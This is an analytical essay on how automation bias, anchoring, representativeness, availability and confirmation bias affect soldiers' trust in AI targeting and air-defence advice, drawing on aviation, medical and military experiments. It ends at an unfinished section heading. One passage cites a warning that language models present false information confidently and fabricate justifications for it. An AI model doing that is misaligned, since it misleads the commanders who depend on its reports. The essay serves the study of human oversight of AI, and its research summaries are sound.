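# How Mental Shortcuts and False Assumptions Shape Trust in Military AI Under Combat Stress

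## Military AI advice and what it means to trust it

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers a person identifications, rankings or recommendations, which the person may accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems for many jobs, including maintenance and logistics. The most consequential is targeting, which means choosing which people or objects to attack and which weapons to use. With decision support, a person decides whether to approve an attack, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force without further human intervention.

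That arrangement protects people only if the human can tell good advice from bad. Soldiers can trust a machine too much or too little, and research on this problem is older than modern AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people rely on machines at the wrong moments, opens with an example of each mistake. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

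### One decision, from sensor to approval

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI risk by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how a single decision might unfold. Analysts ask the software for targets in their area of operations. It combines intercepted communications between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social-media posts from civilians who have noticed unusual military movement. Joining reports from different sensors and sources into one picture in this way is called data fusion. The software also has to classify objects in that picture, for example by labelling a shape under netting a "missile launcher" or a "lorry".

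The analysts then receive a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the collateral damage. One analyst picks a priority target and asks for ways to strike it, and the software drafts courses of action that pair available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. New intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options using only forces already on station. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the added risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. By then the software has contributed to fusion, classification, ranking and drafting the plan.

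An early error carries through to the later steps. If the classifier labels a lorry a "missile launcher", the system ranks it and adds a strike option and a damage estimate, so the commander sees what looks like a fully analysed target. A real launcher that the classifier missed never appears on the list, so nobody has a reason to ask about it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They also point out that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support.

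Actual targeting is more complicated than the sketch. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe a cycle in which people at several levels of command designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets. They are also wary of the word "support", because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when the software often appears to weaken it.

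### Systems in use in 2026

Militaries used computer aids in targeting long before machine learning. Traditional aids, common in air defence, follow rules that programmers wrote in advance and return the same output for the same input. For example, they can calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel level and speed. Machine-learning systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets. They can find objects in imagery, or estimate from a person's contacts whether that person belongs to an armed group, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did in Gaza, but operators often cannot trace how they got from the data to the answer.

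Other software combines these functions. The US military's Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir, draws on intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Users can identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes without leaving the interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A single interface saves time but may leave an analyst with fewer separate tools to compare.

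Large language models, which generate text using patterns learned from other text, are now part of this software too. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite reports that Maven incorporates Anthropic's model Claude, but that arrangement seems to have ended. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and by late September it had replaced Anthropic with OpenAI inside Maven, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). A separate portal, GenAI.mil, gives defence staff general-purpose models from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

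An image classifier may give a label and a score, while a language model can also give a fluent explanation that the human has to judge. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns commanders that language models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does with the advice: following it, checking it or setting it aside. Everyday speech and some research treat the two as the same. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review of trust between soldiers and machines, lists surveys, brain recordings and people's willingness to act on advice as measures of "trust", although the last is a behaviour.

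Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as an attitude based on beliefs about the machine, such as the belief that a classifier rarely confuses lorries with launchers. Calling trust a "belief" is less precise, but it does little harm as long as "trust" still refers to a state of mind and "reliance" to behaviour.

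The distinction matters because trust is not the only thing that determines whether an operator uses a system. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to do so. Workload, perceived risk and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice. A crew may also follow a radar identification it doubts because it has no other source. A commander therefore cannot tell from a questionnaire about trust what a crew will do with a particular recommendation.

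Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability on a given task in given conditions. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They add that trust should have resolution, meaning that a large change in the system's capability produces a similarly large change in trust, and that it should be specific to a function and a moment. For example, an analyst might accept a vehicle detector's output over open desert in daylight but doubt it over a city in fog, and might trust its detections more than the software's estimates of civilian harm.

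Nobody can work out such a judgement from first principles for every recommendation, so people use heuristics, which are mental shortcuts for reaching a judgement from a few cues instead of all the available evidence. A cue is any piece of information that bears on the judgement, such as an aircraft's altitude or a wall in a satellite image. Trust can itself work as a shortcut, since operators can rely on it in place of an understanding of the machine that they lack. The alternative is verification, which means checking a system's output against evidence that does not depend on that output, so reading the software's own summary of its reasons does not count.

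Automation bias is relying on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the analyst approves a strike on the mislabelled lorry although drone video shows people unloading food from it. An omission error is failing to act or notice because the system gave no alert, as when the analyst never examines the real launcher because the software did not flag it. A related problem, complacency, is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant.

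None of these terms fits every bad outcome. An analyst can act on wrong advice without automation bias if they check it thoroughly and the independent evidence is also misleading. Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking, noticing or overweighting evidence for what one already believes, can lead an analyst to accept or reject the machine's advice, depending on what they believed before seeing it.

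Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing. It means rejecting or discounting algorithmic advice that is at least as good as the alternative. One person can show both failings in turn. Lee and See cite evidence that people who at first expect a machine to perform perfectly may stop using it once they find it imperfect. Psychologists call this expectation the perfect automation schema.

### Two rates for measuring reliance

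Like trust scores, acceptance rates alone are a poor measure, because accepting advice is right only when the advice is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that many reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but these figures don't show whether the AI was right in those cases.

The share of correct recommendations that a person follows corresponds to the hit rate, H, in signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with tasks such as spotting blips on radar. The share of wrong recommendations that the person follows corresponds to the false-alarm rate, F. Failing to follow correct advice is under-reliance, and following wrong advice is over-reliance. The gap H − F is a simple index of how well the person tells good advice from bad.

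If a share p of recommendations is correct, and refusing a wrong one always leads to the right decision, the share of right decisions is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). The table applies this formula to four imaginary operators who each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct.

| Operator | Follows correct advice (H) | Follows wrong advice (F) | Gap | Right decisions | Wrong recommendations followed |
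|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 56 | 4 |
| Same judgement, more trust | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 74 | 10 |
| Better judgement | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 80 | 4 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80 | 20 |

In the second row, more trust raises both rates, so the operator makes more right decisions but also follows more than twice as many wrong recommendations. Better judgement raises only the rate for correct advice, which doubles the gap between the two rates. The last two rows have identical accuracy, even though only one of the operators exercises judgement. In a targeting cell, the two operators would differ by sixteen attacks on the wrong object.

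Real people show the first of these patterns. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), each doctor made 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI assistant and reported their trust in it after each one. When their first diagnosis differed from the assistant's, doctors followed 32% of correct AI diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 60% at other times. They followed 26% of wrong ones if their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The two comparisons use different cutoffs on the trust scale, so they can't be combined into a single gap. This part of the study also measured trust without manipulating it, so other factors may have caused the differences.

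Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a broader estimate from ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When people's own answer conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was correct and 20% where it was wrong, a small gap of 14 points. Berger and colleagues analyze people's ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their general willingness to accept advice, and conclude that people fell short on both.

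These figures may not apply to soldiers. They cover only cases where a participant disagreed with the AI, which researchers can identify because participants commit to an answer before they see the AI's. But an analyst who opens a ranked target list may not have formed a view first. Most of the evidence also comes from novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review.

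### What high intensity changes

High-intensity combat differs from these laboratory tasks in the number of decisions, the time for each, the feedback people receive, and the presence of an enemy who wants the software to fail.

Terrill cites defence officials who say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages roughly one target every three minutes, but many teams work in parallel, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on a single target. At this volume, a modest change in how often staff follow wrong advice has large effects. If one in ten of 2,000 recommendations is wrong, staff who follow 20% of the wrong advice will approve 40 bad targets, and staff who follow 50% will approve 100.

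Verifying the AI's recommendations would lower that number, but it takes time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways judge that people under time pressure can hardly check them independently. Short deadlines also change how people think, in addition to leaving them less time.

An enemy hides, uses decoys and feeds false signals to sensors. CSET lists deception among the causes of skewed data. It adds that combat data is scarce, that AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike those they trained on, and that no software, however good, can answer with certainty a question such as what the enemy will do next. A reliability figure from a test range can therefore be accurate when the unit receives the system and wrong a week into the fighting. Operators who calibrated their trust to that figure would then trust the system too much, even if they had been careful.

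Analysts might correct their misplaced trust in an AI if they saw the results of its advice. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study learned the right diagnosis after every case, and could revise their trust thirty times in one session. A strike may leave no clear evidence of who was in the building, or the evidence may reach investigators months later but never the analyst. When an analyst rejects a recommendation, there is usually no evidence of whether it was right. Lee and See describe how both trust and distrust can then reinforce themselves. People who distrust a system do not use it, and so see little that could change their minds. People who trust it highly may monitor it less, so they can miss occasional faults and trust it even more.

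## Mental shortcuts people use when a machine gives advice

Analysts often let a machine's recommendation replace other cues, such as drone video, radio intercepts and patrol reports, instead of weighing them all together.

For example, an analyst might see that the software has labelled a shape under netting a "missile launcher" before examining the image, and so have no view of their own to compare with the label. Reading the label also gives them an answer in a second, whereas finding out what is under the netting would mean calling up older images, looking for vehicle tracks and checking for radio traffic. If the label seems good enough, the analyst stops searching and doesn't open files that may contain evidence that the object is a lorry.

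The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term "automation bias" in 1996, treated it as a heuristic, or mental shortcut. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, lists the three reasons Mosier and Skitka suggested for it: people avoid mental effort when they can, treat the computer as an expert, and feel less responsible for a task they share with it, much as people often work less hard in a group than alone.

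People can stop searching once a machine gives them a first option, as a crash in December 1995 showed. The crew of an American Airlines jet descending towards Cali, Colombia, typed part of the code for a navigation beacon. The flight computer listed the matches, with a beacon at Bogotá, behind the aircraft, at the top. The crew chose it, and the aircraft began turning towards Bogotá and hit a mountain. An analyst with a ranked target list could also choose the first entry and stop looking.

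Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) in which many pilots who received a poor route from an automated planner explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none. Timing also seems to matter. When students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, over-reliance was the more common error if the machine's answer came first, but most students preferred their own judgement if it came afterwards. This comparison is indirect because the researchers measured reliance differently in the two cases.

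### The 1999 flight-task experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment on whether people with an automated aid miss things they would notice without one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on the map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The other half had only the map and gauges.

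The flights contained 100 events that needed attention, and the aid failed on 12 of them. In six cases it gave no prompt, and in the other six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but the instruments were always right, so the students could have caught every failure by checking the instruments.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
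|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was correct | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 on which the aid gave no prompt | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | Wrong advice followed 3.92 times (65%) | Not applicable |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

Over all 100 events, the aided students gave five more correct responses than the unaided students. The paper's abstract reports that the unaided students did better at monitoring, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on about one event in five, they would have had no advantage. This calculation treats every error as equally serious, which a targeting cell could not do.

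The students followed most of the aid's wrong recommendations even though they underestimated its reliability. The aid alerted them to 94% of events, but their average estimate was about 81%. Excessive faith in its reliability therefore does not explain their errors. Students who made more errors tended to believe that following the aid improved their accuracy and that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

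Skitka used written scenarios with other students to test whether those in the simulator had seen the gauges and ignored them or had not looked. In one, 70 students imagined that a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Across 18 versions, Skitka varied how reliable each source was and told the students the figures. They generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. She concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges. A written exercise is weak evidence about behaviour in a simulator, but the result fits the idea that people stop searching early.

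Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes another engine-fire simulation, by Mosier and colleagues in 1992, in which 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its wrong advice, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error.

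Adding a second person may not reduce errors. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the flight task and found no significant difference in either kind of error. This is a concern for commanders who count several signatures on a target as separate checks.

### Anchoring on the first label

Anchoring means starting from an initial estimate and adjusting it too little as new information arrives. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* lists it among the rules of thumb people use to estimate likelihood. An anchored analyst does examine further evidence, unlike the students who never looked at the gauges, but still gives the first label too much weight.

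Suppose a classifier gives a 90% probability that a vehicle is a launcher, and that this figure is accurate. The analyst then sees people unloading sacks from it, which is ten times as likely if the vehicle is a lorry as if it is a launcher. The odds in favour of a launcher should fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, a probability of about 47%. An analyst who lowers the estimate only to 75% has responded to the new evidence, but by far too little.

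Buck-Gengler, Bourne and colleagues (2010), in *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration*, found prominent anchoring in a simulation of military intelligence work, where the task is to infer an enemy's intentions from several sources. They point out that giving the earliest reports the most weight is especially harmful when the situation is changing, because those reports are the most likely to be out of date. The experiment was about the order in which information arrives, so applying its findings to AI labels is an inference, though a small one.

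### Deferring to an apparent authority

People also follow advice because of where it seems to come from. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which participants judged from a player's past choices whether that player would cooperate with them. Some then received advice that the researchers labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Among participants who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% of those without advice cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received "AI" advice to cooperate. Expert advice had no significant effect.

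These participants had already looked at the evidence and formed a view, so a wish to save effort doesn't explain their behavior well. Skitka's group found that believing computers are superior strongly predicted obedience when all the information was visible, but mattered much less when people had to work to find it. A computer's perceived authority may therefore cause the most harm when the contrary evidence is already on the screen.

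In a fictional example from Military Strategy Magazine, an AI system called ARGUS warns an officer that she has 60 seconds to authorise an engagement. She suspects that the enemy is trying to provoke NATO into firing first, but she is inclined to accept the system's advice because it has been right all week. Although the story provides no data, it describes a plausible difficulty. A week of correct advice is real evidence about the system, but she has no quick way to tell whether this case resembles the earlier ones.

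In armed forces, authority also comes from the institution that issues the equipment. Thompson (2021), a US Marine captain, argues in the thesis *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* that users may replace the hard question of whether an AI is trustworthy with easier ones about their feelings or the norms around them. Their trust can then rise or fall even if the software stays the same. Thompson is interested in using this to undermine an opponent's trust in its own systems.

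### Judging by resemblance

A third shortcut, which psychologists call representativeness, is to judge what something is by how closely it matches a familiar pattern. It leads people to neglect how common the thing is.

In a hypothetical district, ten of 1,000 covered vehicles are missile launchers. Nine of the ten launchers have a distinctive long outline, and so do 10% of the other 990 vehicles. An analyst who searches for that outline will find nine launchers and 99 other vehicles, so only about 8% of the matches are real, even though they all look like launchers. The classifier may have learned to use the same outline. If so, its label and the analyst's impression are one piece of evidence, and their agreement should not make anyone more confident.

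The Strategy Bridge's *Do Not Trust Your Gut* lists representativeness and anchoring among four tendencies that harm military planning. It argues from historical analogies, which can show that an error is possible but not how often officers make it.

### Judging by what comes easily to mind

People who use the availability heuristic estimate how likely an event is from how easily they can remember or imagine similar ones. An air-defence crew that lost friends to a drone yesterday may accept an alert today that it would have questioned last week, even if drones are no more common.

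Availability also affects what people believe about the machine. A successful strike on a launcher often produces video of a secondary explosion, which staff may watch several times. The software's errors may be less memorable, so staff who judge by what they remember would overrate the system. The same shortcut can make them distrust it if one failure becomes notorious.

### When experts' shortcuts are accurate

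A US Air Force course reading, Air University's *Cognitive Influences on Decision Making*, calls mental shortcuts "generally reliable", and much research on experienced people supports that view.

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fireground commanders, who rarely had time to compare options. In his recognition-primed decision model, an experienced commander recognises a situation as a familiar type and so knows which cues deserve attention, what to expect next, what goal is realistic and what action is usual. The commander imagines carrying out that action, adjusts it if something would go wrong, and moves to another option only if it cannot be made to work. If events then do not match expectations, the commander reconsiders. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993) collects research on decisions of this kind. It also includes a chapter on bias in teams, so the study of expertise and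 the study of error overlap more than they may seem to.

Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, defends mental shortcuts more generally, arguing that ignoring information is not always a mistake. A simple rule that uses a few good cues can predict better than a method that weighs everything, particularly when data are scarce, because the complicated method also fits random details of past cases. The flight-task results give his view some support, because following the aid raised the students' total score.

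Klein's model also suggests that an AI recommendation leaves out expectations about what will happen next. A commander who recognises a situation forms these expectations along with a course of action, and can later notice if they prove wrong. An analyst who receives only the recommended action is less likely to notice when events don't fit.

In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist better known for studying errors, agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains regular cues and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Confidence is not a sign that either condition holds.

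Someone who works with an AI adviser needs to be able to read the battlefield and to recognize when the adviser fails. Years of service may develop only the first skill. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones, and a 2023 study in which wrong AI suggestions reduced radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience.

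Cues are less likely to stay regular in a new war, because the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage, and suppliers change the software. When the Pentagon replaced the language model inside Maven, anything staff had learned about the old model's typical mistakes may have stopped being useful. A confidence score is a regular cue only if recommendations marked 90% are still right nine times in ten under the new conditions.

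It is even harder to get clear feedback on whether the AI was right. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* compares AI with the M16 rifles that American troops received in Vietnam before anyone understood their flaws. AI errors are, if anything, harder to notice, because a soldier knows at once that a rifle has jammed, whereas a wrong label can look exactly like a right one. *From Reliability to Fit* observes that people may still dispute whether a plan or an assessment of enemy intent was right even after the event, since a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

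Some tasks come closer to meeting the conditions. A crew that uses software to detect incoming drones may learn within minutes whether an alert was right, and on an active front it may get hundreds of chances to learn. Its shortcuts could become good, at least until the enemy starts using a different drone. Analysts who judge whether a particular man belongs to an armed group get little such feedback, even if they process many names.

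### Evidence from soldiers and from civilians

The error rates for the flight task, the engine-fire simulations and the cooperation game all come from studies of civilians. Even the Army laboratory showed its photographs of camouflaged soldiers to college students. In *Human Biases and Errors Impacting Military Decision Making and Implications for AI*, a brief by an Indian colonel, Kodilkar (2025) says that research on bias in military decisions is limited compared with civilian work. The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015) calls anchoring and availability "broadly relevant to the military", but bases this on analyses of large disasters and the general literature.

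These results may not carry over to combat. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to work harder when failure is costly, and suggest that over-reliance might not exist among people whose lives depend on the outcome. They cite interviews with some Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems, though the interviews do not show whether doing so was a mistake. But using the same framework, they also predict that fatigue and extra tasks, both common in combat, increase reliance on a machine.

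## How contradictory information is missed or discounted

Suppose an analyst approves a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a "missile launcher", although drone video shows people unloading sacks from it. The analyst may never have opened the video, or may have played it without noticing the sacks. They may also have noticed the sacks, begun to doubt the label, and approved the strike anyway because the software is usually right.

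A count of wrong decisions does not distinguish between missing contradictory information and discounting it, but the two failures call for different remedies. Placing the video beside the label helps an analyst who would not otherwise have looked for it, but does little for one who watches the video and still believes the label. The second analyst might benefit from a prompt to list the evidence against the label, though this does not help someone who hasn't seen any.

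### Not looking, and looking without noticing

Researchers once studied complacency and automation bias mostly as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained them with a single model based on attention.

The model starts with how inclined an operator is, at a given moment, to leave the machine unchecked. That inclination depends on the operator's attitude to technology, their other work, and how reliable and consistent the machine has been. An operator with a stronger inclination looks at the raw data less often, or looks at it but takes in less. Either way, they end up with an incomplete picture of the situation, which causes no trouble as long as the machine is right. Each time nothing goes wrong, the habit of not checking grows stronger, and only a failure with visible consequences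 weakens it.

People can miss a failure even when the gauge showing it is in plain view. In the 1990s, Parasuraman and colleagues found that moving the automated gauges to the centre of the screen did not stop people from missing failures. People can also remember evidence that wasn't there. After an engine-fire simulation by Mosier and colleagues in 1998, many pilots recalled signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

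Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for attention. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review covering healthcare, aviation and process control, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found automation bias in people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to check. They concluded that the bias goes with mental load in general, not only with multitasking, so an analyst with only one file to examine may also be at risk. The evidence for their conclusion is patchy, since few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a group that had no aid.

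A later experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), complicates their explanation. In a simulation, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with or without software that warned of dangerous prescriptions. When the software was wrong, students missed some errors it had not flagged and acted on some incorrect warnings. The researchers made some prescriptions more complex and interrupted some of the students, but neither change affected how often they made these mistakes. When the software was right, it sharply reduced prescribing errors. Extra load may matter less than the review suggested, or the changes may have been too mild to show its effect. Combat can add far more load than an interrupted prescription, and it can also narrow attention.

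### Seeing the evidence and overruling it

Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who follow wrong advice give too much weight to the machine or simply neglect the other information. Jovchevski and colleagues build on this question to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person attends to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, which means treating a judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

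The analyst who plays the video but misses the sacks fits neither category well. The failure isn't the weak form as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because the analyst tried to verify the label. It isn't the strong form either, because the analyst never registered the contrary evidence. It therefore makes sense to treat looking without noticing as a separate failure.

Jovchevski and colleagues also count evidence as accessible only if a person with the right training could recognise it as contradictory with reasonable effort. If workload or a badly designed screen puts the evidence out of reach, following the advice is not automation bias by their definition. The same would apply if a warning never reached the person deciding, as reportedly happened with an analyst's note before a strike at Minab in Iran, and it would then be a mistake to blame that person's psychology.

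Their main evidence for the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without advice from an AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. The switch improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. In those 38 cases, the experts had looked at the evidence and understood it well enough to get the right answer.

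Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is miscalibrated when it exceeds what the system can do, however confident the person feels. This is their reply to the objection that many of these experts were behaving rationally, since an expert who is unsure of an estimate and has seen the AI do well may have good reason to defer to it, even if it turns out to be wrong this time. In their example, a loan officer is unsure about an applicant with an irregular income and defers to an AI that rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data contained too few people with irregular incomes, so uncertainty doesn't excuse the decision. A military equivalent would be an analyst who accepts a classifier's label for a vehicle in a city while knowing that the classifier learned mostly from images of open desert.

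The reply shows that deference can be a mistake even when a person lacks confidence, but not that all 38 harmful switches were mistakes of this kind. The loan officer is at fault because of what he knew about the AI's weakness, and judging the pathologists the same way would require knowing what each had reason to believe. The 67 switches also leave out cases in which an expert disagreed with the AI and held firm, and without those cases nobody can tell whether the group deferred too readily overall.

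Some people follow advice they don't believe. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it reduced their personal and professional risk. An officer who approves a target for the same reason has not overestimated the software, so more accurate information about its reliability might not change the decision.

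Institutions can also dismiss contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them had turned to theft or fraud than that the software was wrong. The system was not AI, and many of those who relied on it had months to reconsider, so time pressure cannot fully explain their trust in it.

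### How researchers tell the failures apart

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used logs of opened files to identify when participants did not check a drug reference. Fewer participants opened the relevant reference when the software gave wrong advice than when they had no software. Those who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors, both by missing problems and by acting on false warnings. The researchers did not control how long participants looked, so part of the link may reflect differences between careful and careless participants.

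To detect that someone looked at evidence without noticing it, researchers need one record showing that the evidence was in view and another showing that the person can't report what it contained. Eye-tracking supplies only the first. Asking people afterwards is risky because, like Mosier's pilots, they may remember evidence that fits the advice they followed.

The best evidence of overruling is an answer the person gives before seeing the machine's. If an analyst records "lorry", sees the label "missile launcher" and changes the answer, the analyst must have taken in enough of the image to disagree. Rosbach's experiment collected such answers. Without one, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an analyst who opened the video before approving a strike missed the sacks or dismissed them.

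Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone missed contradictory information or discounted it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, their confidence rose and the work felt easier, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. A clinician who has overruled good evidence may therefore feel no more doubt than one who never found any.

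### Confirmation bias as a situation develops

In air defence, evidence arrives over a minute or two rather than all at once, and an operator who forms an early view then has to interpret each new cue. Confirmation bias can affect which display the operator opens next, what they notice on it and how much weight they give it. An early AI label can supply the view that the operator then tries to confirm.

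The order of evidence alone should not change the conclusion. Suppose an aircraft has an even chance of being hostile. One cue is four times as likely to appear if the aircraft is hostile, and another is four times as likely to appear if it is friendly. If the cues are independent, they cancel out in either order, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile returns to 50%.

The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proposed a model in which the order of information affects people's beliefs. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, explains that people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new piece of information, and that contrary evidence has more impact when the current belief is stronger. In a simple version, a cue of strength *s* against a belief *B* lowers it to *B* − *sB*, and a cue of the same strength in favour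 raises it to *B* + *s*(1 − *B*).

If an operator starts with a 50% belief that the aircraft is hostile and each cue has a strength of 0.6, the hostile cue raises the belief to 80% and the friendly cue then cuts it to 32%. In the opposite order, the belief falls to 20% and then rises to 68%. The same two cues therefore leave one operator thinking the aircraft is probably friendly and another thinking it is probably hostile. Psychologists call this a recency effect, because the latest information has the most influence. In a primacy effect, the earliest information has the most influence.

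Leonard Adelman and Terry Bresnick tested whether the order of information affects the judgment of officers who operated Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system. They published a first study in 1992. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) reports a later experiment in which officers used the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, and received the same information in different sequences. Under certain conditions, the sequence changed how they identified and engaged aircraft. This is stronger evidence about soldiers than a written exercise with students would be, although the experimenters varied the order of information rather than the advice of an AI.

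The order in which information arrived did not always have the same effect. Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, an account of research with individual officers and two-person teams, says that participants give more weight to early information if they can explain away the latest information, and more weight to the latest if they can't.

For example, an aircraft might appear in a corridor reserved for friendly flights and then leave it. An officer who already thinks it is friendly could decide that the pilot is avoiding a threat. One who saw it outside the corridor first might suspect an enemy using the corridor as cover. Both interpretations are possible, but the order of events has changed how the officer interprets the same movement. The simple version of Einhorn and Hogarth's model can't produce this result because it gives a cue the same strength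 wherever it appears in the sequence.

In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), doctors estimated the chance that a patient had suffered a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain rather than a brain tumour. A history of lung cancer reduced that estimate more when it came at the end of the case than at the beginning. This recency effect appeared whether the doctors gave one estimate at the end or a new one after each piece of information. Einhorn and Hogarth's model predicts primacy when people give only one final estimate, so the recency effect in that condition contradicts it.

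The evidence shows that the order in which information arrives can change an expert's judgement, but it does not support a general rule that first impressions outweigh later information. Early opinions do seem to persist in some settings. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite research in which jurors' final verdicts tended to match their initial opinions. An air-defence crew could do the opposite and abandon a sound identification because of one late, misleading cue.

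Explaining away contradictory information can be reasonable. An aircraft that moves oddly may be a friendly one avoiding a threat, and one odd movement need not overturn good evidence. But doing this repeatedly is dangerous. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that an aircraft is friendly, and then sees three independent cues that are each twice as likely if it is hostile. The probability that it is friendly should fall to 67% after one cue, 50% after two and 33% after three. An officer who explains away each cue separately, and gives none of the cues any weight, will still be 80% sure when the aircraft comes within range.

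### Why people check reliable aids less

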